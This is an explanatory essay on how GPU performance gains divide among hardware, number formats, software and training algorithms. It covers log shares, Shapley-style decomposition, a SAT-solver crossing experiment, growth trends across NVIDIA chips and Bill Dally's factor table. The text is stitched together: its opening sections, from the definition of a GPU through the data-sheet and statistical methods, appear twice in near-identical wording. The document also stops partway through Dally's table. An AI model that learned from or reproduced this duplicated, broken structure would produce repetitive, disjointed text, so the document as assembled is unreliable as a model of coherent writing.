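# Hardware, software and algorithms as sources of GPU performance gains

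## What does it mean to divide a performance gain into parts?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a computer chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, a task in which the same arithmetic applies to millions of separate pixels. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, suit the same chips, because nearly all of their work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. The American company NVIDIA has over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

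The AI speed that NVIDIA advertises for its GPUs has risen more than a thousandfold in about a decade, and over the same years researchers learned to train a model of given ability with far less computing. Factories made smaller transistors, designers arranged them differently, programmers wrote faster code, and researchers replaced whole methods of training. Dividing the gain into parts means estimating how much each of these changes contributed. The estimates matter because some changes can continue longer than others. For instance, a chip that already calculates with 4-bit numbers can't drop many more bits.

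In the history of computing, the contribution of algorithms has varied widely from problem to problem, so their share of a performance gain can't be assumed in advance. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) reviews a study by Sherry and Thompson of 113 standard problems in computer science. For 30 to 43% of the problems, better algorithms brought gains at least as large as those from Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip. For around half, the algorithms hardly improved.

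### The chip and its vocabulary

Transistors are the microscopic electrical switches that make up a chip's circuits. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion of them. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a nominal size such as 28 nm or 4 nm. A newer node generally fits more transistors into the same area. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Its size is limited because the machines that print the circuit patterns can expose only a certain area at once. Since its Blackwell generation of 2024, NVIDIA has avoided this limit by joining two dies in one package.

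Clock speed is the number of steps a chip's circuits take per second, usually one to a few billion. Every step uses energy, which turns into heat, so each chip has a power limit. Data sheets list this limit as thermal design power, roughly the heat in watts that the cooling system must be able to remove. For NVIDIA's B300, released in 2025, it is 1,100 watts.

Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year; people now usually take Moore's law to mean a doubling about every two years. Under a companion rule, Dennard scaling, smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, so a chip of the same size could hold more of them and run them faster while staying about as cool. This rule broke down in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank. Since then, adding transistors has not automatically made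 chips faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that GPU improvements have generally brought higher energy use and higher prices, unlike improvements in ordinary processors in the late twentieth century. The claim that the AI performance of GPUs grows much faster than Moore's law predicts is called Huang's law, after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang.

A GPU's arithmetic units are grouped into what NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. An ordinary unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock step. A tensor core, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, multiplies small matrices with a single instruction. The earliest version multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third, performing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per step. A chip's maximum speed is the number of units times the operations each performs per step times the clock speed. A chip with 500 of these tensor cores and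 a clock speed of 1.5 billion steps per second could perform 500 × 128 × 1.5 billion operations per second, or 96 trillion. Speeds are usually given in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) or petaflops (thousands of trillions).

The result depends on the number format, which is how the chip stores a number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. A 4-bit format can represent only sixteen values, so the arithmetic is coarse, but the circuits are small and each number takes little memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits doubles a tensor core's speed. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have also offered structured sparsity, which lets the chip skip multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero.

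Arithmetic units can't work on numbers until the numbers reach them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip and its main memory, up to 22 trillion bytes per second for Rubin. How much bandwidth matters depends on the task. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a large body of text. This takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can reuse it for many tokens, so training tends to keep the arithmetic units busy.

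A finished model generates text one token at a time, and for every token the chip must read the parameters from memory again. NVIDIA describes this phase as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound", and a rough calculation with Rubin's figures supports this. The chip runs at up to 50 petaflops in a 4-bit format and reads 22 trillion bytes per second, which allows about 2,300 operations per byte. One byte holds two 4-bit parameters, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A program that writes a single reply at a time therefore uses only about four operations per byte, under 0.2% of the chip's theoretical maximum. Operators avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter it reads for several replies.

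### Three meanings of performance

People mean different things when they call a chip or a system faster. Peak throughput is the most operations per second the chip can theoretically perform in a stated number format. Delivered throughput is the rate a real program gets from it. A third measure is the time, money or energy needed to reach a fixed result, either training a model to a given level of ability or producing a given amount of text of a given quality.

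Suppose a programmer rewrites a training program so that it fetches each number from memory less often. The chip's peak throughput stays the same, but delivered throughput rises and the training run gets shorter. Now suppose a researcher finds a training method that reaches the same ability with half the text. The chip performs as many operations per second as before, but training time falls by half. Software tuning can therefore improve delivered throughput and training time but never the peak, while a better training algorithm can improve training time alone. Data sheets give the peak but not the other two measures, so someone who reads only data sheets will attribute the whole gain to hardware.

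Researchers who study algorithms often count the operations a method needs, so that the speed of the chip doesn't affect the comparison. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the operations needed for the same result.

Even the gain in peak throughput depends on the task. NVIDIA's comparison of Blackwell with Rubin shows the 4-bit peak rising from 10 to 50 petaflops for running models, a factor of 5, but from 10 to 35 for training them, a factor of 3.5. The higher figure requires circuits that compress data on the fly.

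### Multiplying and taking shares

The three measures fit together in one formula:

time to a fixed result = operations needed ÷ (peak throughput × fraction of the peak achieved)

Improvements in the separate terms multiply. Suppose a new chip has 10 times the peak throughput, tuning raises the fraction achieved from 30% to 45% (a factor of 1.5), and a better training algorithm cuts the number of operations to a quarter (a factor of 4). The run is then 10 × 1.5 × 4 = 60 times faster.

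The factors 10, 1.5 and 4 multiply to 60 but add up to 15.5, so the gain of 60 can't simply be divided among them. Their logarithms, however, add up to the logarithm of 60. A factor's log share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The chip's share is log 10 / log 60, or 56%, the training algorithm's is 34%, and the tuning's is 10%. The shares add up to 100% whatever base is used for the logarithms.

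A factor's log share depends on the total gain as well as on the factor's own gain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculated the log share of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The paper estimated that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, out of a total algorithmic gain of roughly 20,000-fold over nine years. Its log share is therefore log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20%, which is much larger than the plain ratio of 7 to 20,000. If the total had been only 100-fold, the same sevenfold gain would have had a share of 42%, so a log share should be reported together with its total. A factor with a small share can still be important, since doing without the transformer would, on this estimate, require seven times the computing.

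### When the parts depend on each other

So far each factor has had a fixed size. In practice a new chip often helps a new program more than an old one, because programmers write the new program with the chip's new features in mind. Take a chip that runs the old program 5 times faster than its predecessor did and the new program 10 times faster. The new program gains 3 times on the old chip and 6 times on the new one. Speeds relative to the starting point are then:

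| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 1 | 3 |
| New chip | 5 | 30 |

An engineer who replaces the chip and then the program measures a 5-fold gain from the chip and a 6-fold gain from the program. A colleague who replaces the program first measures a 3-fold gain from the program and a 10-fold gain from the chip. Both measured correctly and found the same 30-fold total, but the chip's share of that total, on a log scale, is 47% in the first order and 68% in the second.

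The usual remedy comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a group's winnings by giving each member the average of what they add on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, made this rule the basis of a general method for dividing an outcome among its causes, with income inequality as the main application. When factors multiply, one averages their logarithms, which is equivalent to taking a geometric mean. The chip's factor is then √(5 × 10), about 7.1, and the program's is √(3 × 6), about 4.2. Their product is again 30, and the chip's log share is 58%.

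The chip alone gives a gain of 5 and the program alone gives 3, which would multiply to 15. The actual total is 30, so a further doubling arises only when the two are combined. The method splits this doubling equally in logarithms, which credits the chip with 5 × √2, or about 7.1, and the program with 3 × √2, or about 4.2. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with the same structure. It also lists four properties that no other rule has together: the contributions add up to the whole, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and the contributions scale and add in step with the outcome.

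That is a good argument for the method as bookkeeping, but it doesn't make 7.1 a property of the chip. A buyer with the old program gains a factor of 5 and a buyer with the new program gains a factor of 10, so neither gains 7.1. The method also needs a lot of data, because it requires a value for every combination of old and new. Two factors require four values, and five factors, such as transistors, chip design, number formats, software and training algorithms, require 32.

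The parts of a gain can also overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a series of improvements to language models one by one. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but all the improvements together gave a gain of only 7.9. Some of them evidently did part of the same job, so multiplying separately measured gains may greatly overstate the total. The researchers also found scale-dependent gains, which grow with the amount of computing. A bigger machine makes the better algorithm more valuable, and credit for that increase is as hard to divide between hardware and algorithms as credit for the extra factor of 2 above is to assign.

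### Where the factors come from

The arithmetic needs numbers to work on, and researchers get them in three ways.

The easiest method is accounting from data sheets. Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton describe a version of it on the blog Computer Architecture Today. They use a chip's process node, die size and power limit to estimate how much faster than an older chip its transistors alone should make it. They then divide the actual gain by this estimate and attribute the result to "chip specialization", a measure of how well the designers used the transistors they had. If a chip is twice as fast as its rival but has four times the transistors, the result is one half, meaning the design makes worse use of its transistors.

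A crude calculation for Blackwell and Rubin illustrates the method. The transistor count rose from 208 to 336 billion, a factor of 1.6. Transistors have a log share of 38% in the 3.5-fold rise in peak training speed, and 30% in the fivefold rise in peak speed for running models. The remainder covers everything else, including changes in clock speed and power that a fuller account would separate out. Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge that when they start from the measured speed of real applications, their own remainder contains software libraries and new algorithms as well as chip design. Data sheets exist for nearly every chip, so Del Sozzo and colleagues could use them to compare 102 NVIDIA GPUs released over almost two decades, which would have been impossible with any single test program. They caution that real programs may not reach the listed peaks, and that they had to infer some values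 because NVIDIA now publishes less detail than it used to.

Statistical estimates also use a remainder, but a different one. Ho and colleagues collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, recording each model's size, the amount of its training text and its score at predicting words. They fitted an equation in which error falls as size and text grow, and added a time trend, as though every parameter and token became slightly more effective each year. The trend captures any improvement that size and text don't explain, and is called algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this interpretation. The trend doesn't separate better algorithms from better text. And because bigger models and better methods arrived in the same years, the data provide only weak grounds for separating their effects. The second problem seems more serious to me, since more data of the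 same sort would not fix it.

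## What does it mean to divide a performance gain into parts?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a computer chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires applying the same arithmetic to millions of pixels. GPUs also suit neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, because nearly all of a neural network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. The American company NVIDIA has over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues.

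The AI speed that NVIDIA advertises for its GPUs has risen more than a thousandfold in about a decade. Over the same years, researchers learned to train a model of a given ability with far less computing. These gains came from smaller transistors, different chip designs, faster code and new training methods. Dividing the gain into parts means estimating how much each of these changes contributed. The estimates matter because some changes can continue longer than others. For example, a chip that already calculates with 4-bit numbers has little room to gain speed by using fewer bits.

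Algorithms have improved much more for some computing problems than for others, so their share of a performance gain can't be assumed in advance. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) reviews a study by Sherry and Thompson of 113 standard computer science problems. For 30 to 43% of the problems, better algorithms brought gains at least as large as those from Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip. For around half, the algorithms hardly improved.

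### The chip and its vocabulary

A chip's circuits are made of transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches. NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU has 336 billion of them. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named for a nominal size such as 28 nm or 4 nm, and a newer node generally packs more transistors into the same area. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Its size is limited because the machines that print the circuit patterns can expose only a limited area at once. Since its Blackwell generation of 2024, NVIDIA has joined two dies in one package to get around this limit.

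Clock speed is the number of steps a chip's circuits take per second, usually one to a few billion. Each step uses energy, which turns into heat, so each chip has a power limit. Data sheets list this limit as thermal design power, roughly the heat in watts that the cooling system must be able to carry away. For NVIDIA's B300, released in 2025, it is 1,100 watts.

Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year; people now usually take Moore's law to mean a doubling about every two years. Under a companion rule, Dennard scaling, smaller transistors also needed proportionally less power, so a chip of the same size could hold more of them and run them faster while staying about as cool. This rule broke down in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage along with the transistor size. Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that GPU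 improvements, unlike those of ordinary processors in the late twentieth century, have generally brought higher energy use and higher prices. Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that the AI performance of GPUs grows much faster than Moore's law.

A GPU's arithmetic units sit in groups that NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. An ordinary unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock step. A tensor core, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, multiplies small matrices with a single instruction. The first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per step. A chip with 500 of these tensor cores and a clock speed of 1.5 billion steps per second could therefore perform at most 500 × 128 × 1.5 billion, or 96 trillion, operations per second. People usually give these speeds in teraflops (trillions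 of operations per second) or petaflops (thousands of trillions).

The result depends on the number format, the way the chip stores a number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. A 4-bit format can distinguish at most sixteen values, so the arithmetic is coarse, but its circuits are small and each number takes little memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues' rule of thumb is that halving the bits doubles the speed of a tensor core. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have also offered structured sparsity, which lets the chip skip multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero.

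Numbers have to reach the arithmetic units before a calculation can start. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip and its main memory, up to 22 trillion bytes per second for Rubin. How much bandwidth matters depends on the task. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a large body of text. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² operations. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can use it for many tokens, so training tends to keep the arithmetic units busy.

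A finished model generates text one token at a time, and the chip must read the parameters from memory again for each token. NVIDIA describes this phase as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound", and a rough calculation with Rubin's figures supports that. At 50 petaflops in a 4-bit format and 22 trillion bytes per second, the chip could perform about 2,300 operations for each byte it reads. One byte holds two 4-bit parameters, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A program that writes a single reply at a time therefore performs only about four operations per byte, under 0.2% of the chip's theoretical maximum. Operators avoid much of this waste by serving many users at once, so that each read from memory contributes to many replies.

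### Three meanings of performance

People mean different things when they call a chip or a system faster. Peak throughput is the most operations per second the chip can theoretically perform in a stated number format. Delivered throughput is the rate a real program achieves on it. A third measure is the time, money or energy needed to reach a fixed result, such as training a model to a given level of ability or producing a given amount of text of a given quality.

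Suppose a programmer rewrites a training program so that it fetches each number from memory less often. The chip's peak stays the same, but delivered throughput rises and the training run gets shorter. Now suppose a researcher finds a training method that reaches the same ability with half the text. The chip performs the same number of operations per second as before, but the cost of the result falls by half. Software tuning can therefore improve delivered throughput and cost but never the peak, while a better training algorithm can improve the cost alone. Because data sheets give the peak, someone who reads only them will attribute the whole gain to hardware.

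Researchers who study algorithms often count operations, so that the speed of the chip doesn't affect the comparison. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the computation needed for the same result.

Even the gain in peak throughput between two chips can depend on the workload. In NVIDIA's own comparison of Blackwell with Rubin, the 4-bit peak rises from 10 to 50 petaflops for running models, a factor of 5, but from 10 to 35 for training them, a factor of 3.5. The 50-petaflop figure relies on circuits that compress data on the fly.

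### Multiplying and taking shares

The measures fit together in one formula:

time to a fixed result = operations needed ÷ (peak throughput × fraction of the peak achieved)

Improvements in the terms multiply. Suppose a new chip has 10 times the peak speed, tuning raises the fraction of peak achieved from 30% to 45% (a factor of 1.5), and a better training algorithm cuts the number of operations to a quarter (a factor of 4). The training run is then 10 × 1.5 × 4 = 60 times faster.

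The gains from the chip (10), the tuning (1.5) and the training algorithm (4) multiply to 60 but add up to only 15.5, so they can't serve as shares of the 60. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so we can give each factor a log share, which is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The chip's share is log 10 / log 60, or 56%. The training algorithm gets 34% and the tuning 10%. The shares add up to 100%, and the base of the logarithm doesn't affect them.

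A log share means little without the total it belongs to. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates one for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It estimates that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, out of a total algorithmic gain of roughly 20,000-fold over nine years. Its log share is therefore log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20%. If the total had been only 100-fold, the same sevenfold gain would have had a share of 42%. A factor with a small share can still matter, since anyone who gave up the transformer would, on this estimate, need seven times the computing.

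### When the parts depend on each other

So far each factor has had a fixed size. In practice a new chip often helps a new program more than an old one, because programmers write the new program with the chip's new features in mind. Take a chip that runs the old program 5 times faster than its predecessor did and the new program 10 times faster. The new program gains 3 times on the old chip and 6 times on the new one. Speeds relative to the starting point are then:

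| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 1 | 3 |
| New chip | 5 | 30 |

An engineer who replaces the chip and then the program measures a fivefold gain from the chip and a sixfold gain from the program. A colleague who replaces the program first measures a threefold gain from the program and a tenfold gain from the chip. Both measure correctly and get a total gain of 30 times, but the chip's share of the logarithm of that gain is 47% when it is replaced first and 68% when it is replaced second.

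The usual remedy comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each member of a group a share of its winnings equal to what that member adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the members could join. In *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, Shorrocks (2013) used this rule to build a general method for dividing an outcome among its causes, which he developed to study inequality. When the factors multiply, one averages their logarithms, which is equivalent to taking a geometric mean. The chip gets √(5 × 10), about 7.1, and the program gets √(3 × 6), about 4.2. Their product is still 30, and the chip's log share is 58%.

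These numbers can also be derived more simply. The chip alone gives a factor of 5 and the program alone gives a factor of 3, which would make 15. The actual total is 30, so combining them adds a further factor of 2. Splitting this equally in logarithms gives each a factor of √2, so the chip's contribution is 5 × √2, or about 7.1, and the program's is 3 × √2, or about 4.2. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar case with sums in place of products. It also lists four properties that no other rule combines: the contributions add up to the whole, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and the contributions scale and add in step with the outcome.

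That is a good argument for the method as bookkeeping, but 7.1 is not a property of the chip, because the gain depends on the program. A buyer gains 5 with the old program or 10 with the new one, and neither gain is 7.1. The method also requires a value for every combination of old and new, which means four values for two factors and 32 for five, such as transistors, chip design, number formats, software and training algorithms.

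Improvements can also overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested a series of changes to language models one by one and found gains that multiply to 21.7. All the changes together gave a gain of 7.9, so multiplying separately measured gains may greatly overstate the total. The same experiments showed that some gains grow with the amount of computing. These scale-dependent gains tie algorithms directly to hardware, because a bigger machine increases the better algorithm's advantage, and the credit for that increase is as hard to assign as the extra factor of 2 above.

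### Where the factors come from

The easiest way to get numbers for this arithmetic is to work from data sheets. Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton describe a version of this method on the blog Computer Architecture Today. From a chip's process node, die size and power limit, they estimate how much faster its transistors alone should make it than an older chip. They divide the actual gain by this estimate and attribute the result to "chip specialization", a measure of how well the designers used the transistors they had. If a chip is twice as fast as another but its transistors alone should have made it four times as fast, the result is one half, which means its design makes worse use of its transistors.

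A crude account of the step from Blackwell to Rubin separates out only the transistor count, which rose from 208 to 336 billion, a factor of 1.6. Transistors then have a log share of 38% of the 3.5-fold rise in peak training performance, and 30% of the fivefold rise in peak performance for running models. The remainder includes everything else, including any changes in clock speed and power that a fuller account would separate out. Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge that their own remainder combines software libraries and new algorithms with chip design. Still, data sheets exist for nearly every chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues used them to compare 102 NVIDIA GPUs from almost two decades, and argue that no benchmark covers the whole period. They caution that real programs may not reach the peaks, and that they had to infer some values because NVIDIA now publishes less detail than it used to.

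Statistical estimates also use a remainder, under another name. Ho and colleagues recorded the size, amount of training text and word-prediction score of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation in which error falls as size and text grow, and added a time trend, as though each parameter and token became slightly more effective every year. The trend includes any improvement that size and text don't explain, and Ho and colleagues count it as algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that it combines the effects of better algorithms and better text. They also note that models grew in the same years that methods improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. More models from those years would not help much, because the same two changes would coincide in them.

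A crossing experiment avoids the need for a remainder by running both the old and the new program on both the old and the new machine, which fills in all four cells of the table. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this for the satisfiability problem, or SAT, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. The task in SAT is to find true and false values for the variables in a logical formula, such as "x or y, but not both", that make the formula true, or to establish that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check hardware and software, and the formulas can have tens of thousands of variables.

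Fichte and colleagues took a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019, three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and 200 puzzles, with 15 minutes for each attempt. That makes 600 attempts per cell, of which this many succeeded:

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 158 | 240 |
| New solvers | 281 | 573 |

The three new solvers on the old machine solved 281 puzzles in total, against 240 for the three old solvers on the new machine. If each puzzle counts only once per team, the teams tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, with a slight advantage for the new solvers. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a later survey article, cites the experiment for the claim that algorithmic progress "dominates", but these scores don't support so strong a claim.

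With all four cells filled, Shapley's averaging is easy, and because the entries are counts of puzzles, it can use addition instead of logarithms. Successes rose by 415. The new machine adds 82 for the old solvers and 292 for the new ones, an average of 187. The new solvers add 123 on the old machine and 333 on the new one, an average of 228. Hardware therefore accounts for 45% of the gain and the solvers for 55%. But the two changes made separately add only 82 + 123 = 205 successes. The other 210, about half of the gain, came only from making both changes together. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition for SAT solvers, solved 195 puzzles on the new machine but only 77 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that heavy tuning for modern hardware is part of the reason.

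The split would be different with other puzzles. Fichte and colleagues chose a set that old solvers could partly handle and new ones still found hard, and they warn against generalising from it. They also ran modern operating systems on both machines and recompiled old solvers where they had the source code, so neither part of the split includes two decades of progress in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code.

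One cell of the table is often empty. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, studied programs that find the best solution under constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Old code ran about 20 times faster on a new computer. On that computer, new code was about 9 times faster than old code for linear programs, the simpler class of problems, and about 50 times faster for problems that also require whole-number answers. The total gains are about 180 and 1,000 times, and hardware's log share is 58% for linear programs and 43% for the harder class. These shares come from changing the computer first and the program second. The reverse order can't be measured because the new code doesn't run on the old computer.

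The same difficulty arises in comparing GPUs. Before 2016, NVIDIA's chips could handle 16-bit arithmetic only through software emulation, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. A program written around 16-bit numbers may therefore gain little or nothing on an older chip. In that case, counting the change of program before the change of chip credits nearly all the gain to the hardware.

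## How much faster have GPUs become, and how does NVIDIA explain it?

Estimates of how much faster data-centre GPUs become in a decade range from about 20-fold to several thousandfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the peak 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's chips grew by 62.3% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 127 over ten years. NVIDIA's comparisons give a factor of 1,000 or more. The estimates differ mostly because they treat number formats differently, and the same problem affects NVIDIA's explanation of the gain.

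### The trend across 102 chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the data-sheet values of GPUs released from 2007 to 2025:

Y = α × e^(βt)

Here Y is the quantity of interest, such as speed, t is the year, and α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. The logarithm of Y rises linearly with t, so ordinary linear regression can find the slope, β. The annual growth rate is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For 16-bit speed, β is about 0.484, so speed grows 62.3% a year and doubles every 1.43 years.

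They ran the regression on all 102 chips and again on 18 chips that were each the fastest of their year. Compounding their annual rates gives these ten-year factors:

| | All GPUs, per year | Ten-year factor | Fastest GPUs, per year | Ten-year factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 127 | 68.7% | 187 |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 63 | 57.8% | 96 |
| FP64 speed (chips with many 64-bit units) | 40.1% | 29 | 41.2% | 32 |
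| Memory size | 23.4% | 8.2 | 29.8% | 14 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 7.7 | 29.6% | 13 |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 4.0 | 22.7% | 7.7 |
| Power limit | 4.6% | 1.6 | 8.6% | 2.3 |

Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, gives a factor of 32 in ten years, so 16-bit and 32-bit speed both grew faster than that. But Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Intel's desktop processors improved slightly faster in the late 1990s than the fastest GPUs have since 2007. Dennard scaling still worked then, and smaller transistors delivered much of the gain without a change of number format.

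The curve fits well, but the growth came in jumps. NVIDIA added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, and together they raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. The annual rate averages those jumps with the slower years around them, so it's a poor predictor of how much faster the next chip will be.

Part of the gain in low-precision speed also came from sacrificing high-precision speed. The 64-bit speed of the fastest chips peaked at 67 teraflops with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. The B300 has so few 64-bit units that Del Sozzo and colleagues left it out of the main FP64 trend. They presume that NVIDIA has reused the transistors for the formats AI needs. As AI developers gained speed, physicists who simulate fluids in 64-bit arithmetic therefore lost it.

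Memory bandwidth grew far more slowly than arithmetic, even though NVIDIA switched its main data-centre chips to faster stacked memory in 2016. That change alone raised the best bandwidth from 333 to 732 billion bytes per second. The number of 16-bit operations a chip can perform for every byte it can read rose by 32.5% a year, or about 17-fold in ten years. A program limited by memory bandwidth, such as a model generating one reply at a time, therefore gained closer to 8-fold than to 127-fold.

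Prices rose too. The 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, or about 31-fold in ten years. This figure is less reliable than the others because Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of the chips, and large customers negotiate their own prices. The 16-bit speed per watt of the fastest chips grew by 55.4% a year, or about 82-fold in ten years. The power limit across all the chips grew slowly, partly because a standard restricts the usual type of plug-in card to about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs have limits between 200 and 300 watts.

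All the speeds assume the chip's boost clock, a speed it can hold only for a limited time before it exceeds its power limit and has to slow down.

### Why other estimates differ so much

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that 16-bit speed grows 36% a year, or about 22-fold in ten years. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Epoch AI's data cover about 170 devices from many manufacturers, so chips that few AI developers use strongly influence the trend. Epoch AI also keeps tensor cores and ordinary arithmetic units in separate series.

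Neither of Epoch AI's separate series for ordinary units and tensor cores shows the nearly sixfold increase in 16-bit matrix multiplication speed from the P100 of 2016 to the V100 of 2017. The P100 reaches 21 teraflops on its ordinary units and has no tensor cores. The V100 reaches 31 teraflops on its ordinary units and about 120 on its tensor cores. The series for ordinary units therefore shows a rise of about half, and the series for tensor cores doesn't include the P100.

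Separate series show how quickly one kind of circuit improves. When Epoch AI announced its hardware database, it put that growth at around 20% a year for raw operations per second, and counted tensor cores and smaller formats as further gains. The pooled figure is a better measure of the total gain available to AI developers. Del Sozzo and colleagues also point out that ordinary units and tensor cores share the chip's limited area. NVIDIA can therefore raise the speed of one by shrinking the other.

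Huang's law is at the other extreme, though sources give different rates for it. An older comparison by Epoch AI lists it as a doubling every 1.08 years, or about 90% a year. At the COMPUTEX trade fair in 2024, Jensen Huang presented a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, which Del Sozzo and colleagues convert to 138% a year. At that rate, performance would grow about 5,800-fold in ten years. Huang compared the P100 at 19 teraflops with the B200 at 20,000, but the P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers with structured sparsity.

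In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the B200 reaches about 2,250 teraflops, 118 times the P100's speed, or a gain of 82% a year. Switching to less precise 4-bit numbers multiplies the speed by a further 4.4 or so, and sparsity, which skips zeros, doubles it again. On a log scale, these two changes account for roughly 30% of Huang's thousandfold gain.

Del Sozzo and colleagues call the 138% an overestimate for this reason, and add that the number of bits can't keep falling. This seems a good reason not to extrapolate the trend, but the thousandfold figure is still an accurate measure of past gains for a program that can run on 4-bit numbers with half its parameters set to zero.

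Their own trend also includes some change of format. GPUs from before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits, so the researchers entered the 32-bit speed in the 16-bit series, which therefore includes one halving of the number of bits. If that halving doubled the speed, removing it would lower the growth rate from 62% to about 56% a year. The 32-bit series has a similar break in 2020, when it switches to the tensor cores' TF32 format, which has 19 bits despite its name.

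### Bill Dally's list of factors

NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has explained the gain in GPU performance in several talks. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) divided a thousandfold rise over ten years into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200 and a 5,000-fold rise over twelve years. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026) described how he had arrived at some of the numbers.

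All three talks use a chart of the speed at which single GPUs run finished models. Each chip appears at its fastest, in whatever format that requires:

| GPU | Year | Process node | Trillion operations per second | Gain over previous chip | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 3.94 | | 32-bit arithmetic only |
| M40 | 2015 | 28 nm | 6.84 | 1.7 | |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 21.2 | 3.1 | FP16 |
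| V100 | 2017 | 16 nm | 125 | 5.9 | Tensor cores |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 16 nm | 261 | 2.1 | 8-bit integers in tensor cores |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 1,248 | 4.8 | Structured sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 4,000 | 3.2 | FP8 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 20,000 | 5.0 | FP4, two dies |

Dally divides the total as follows. The log shares are calculated from his factors:

| Factor | K20X to H100 | Log share | K20X to B200 | Log share |
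|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
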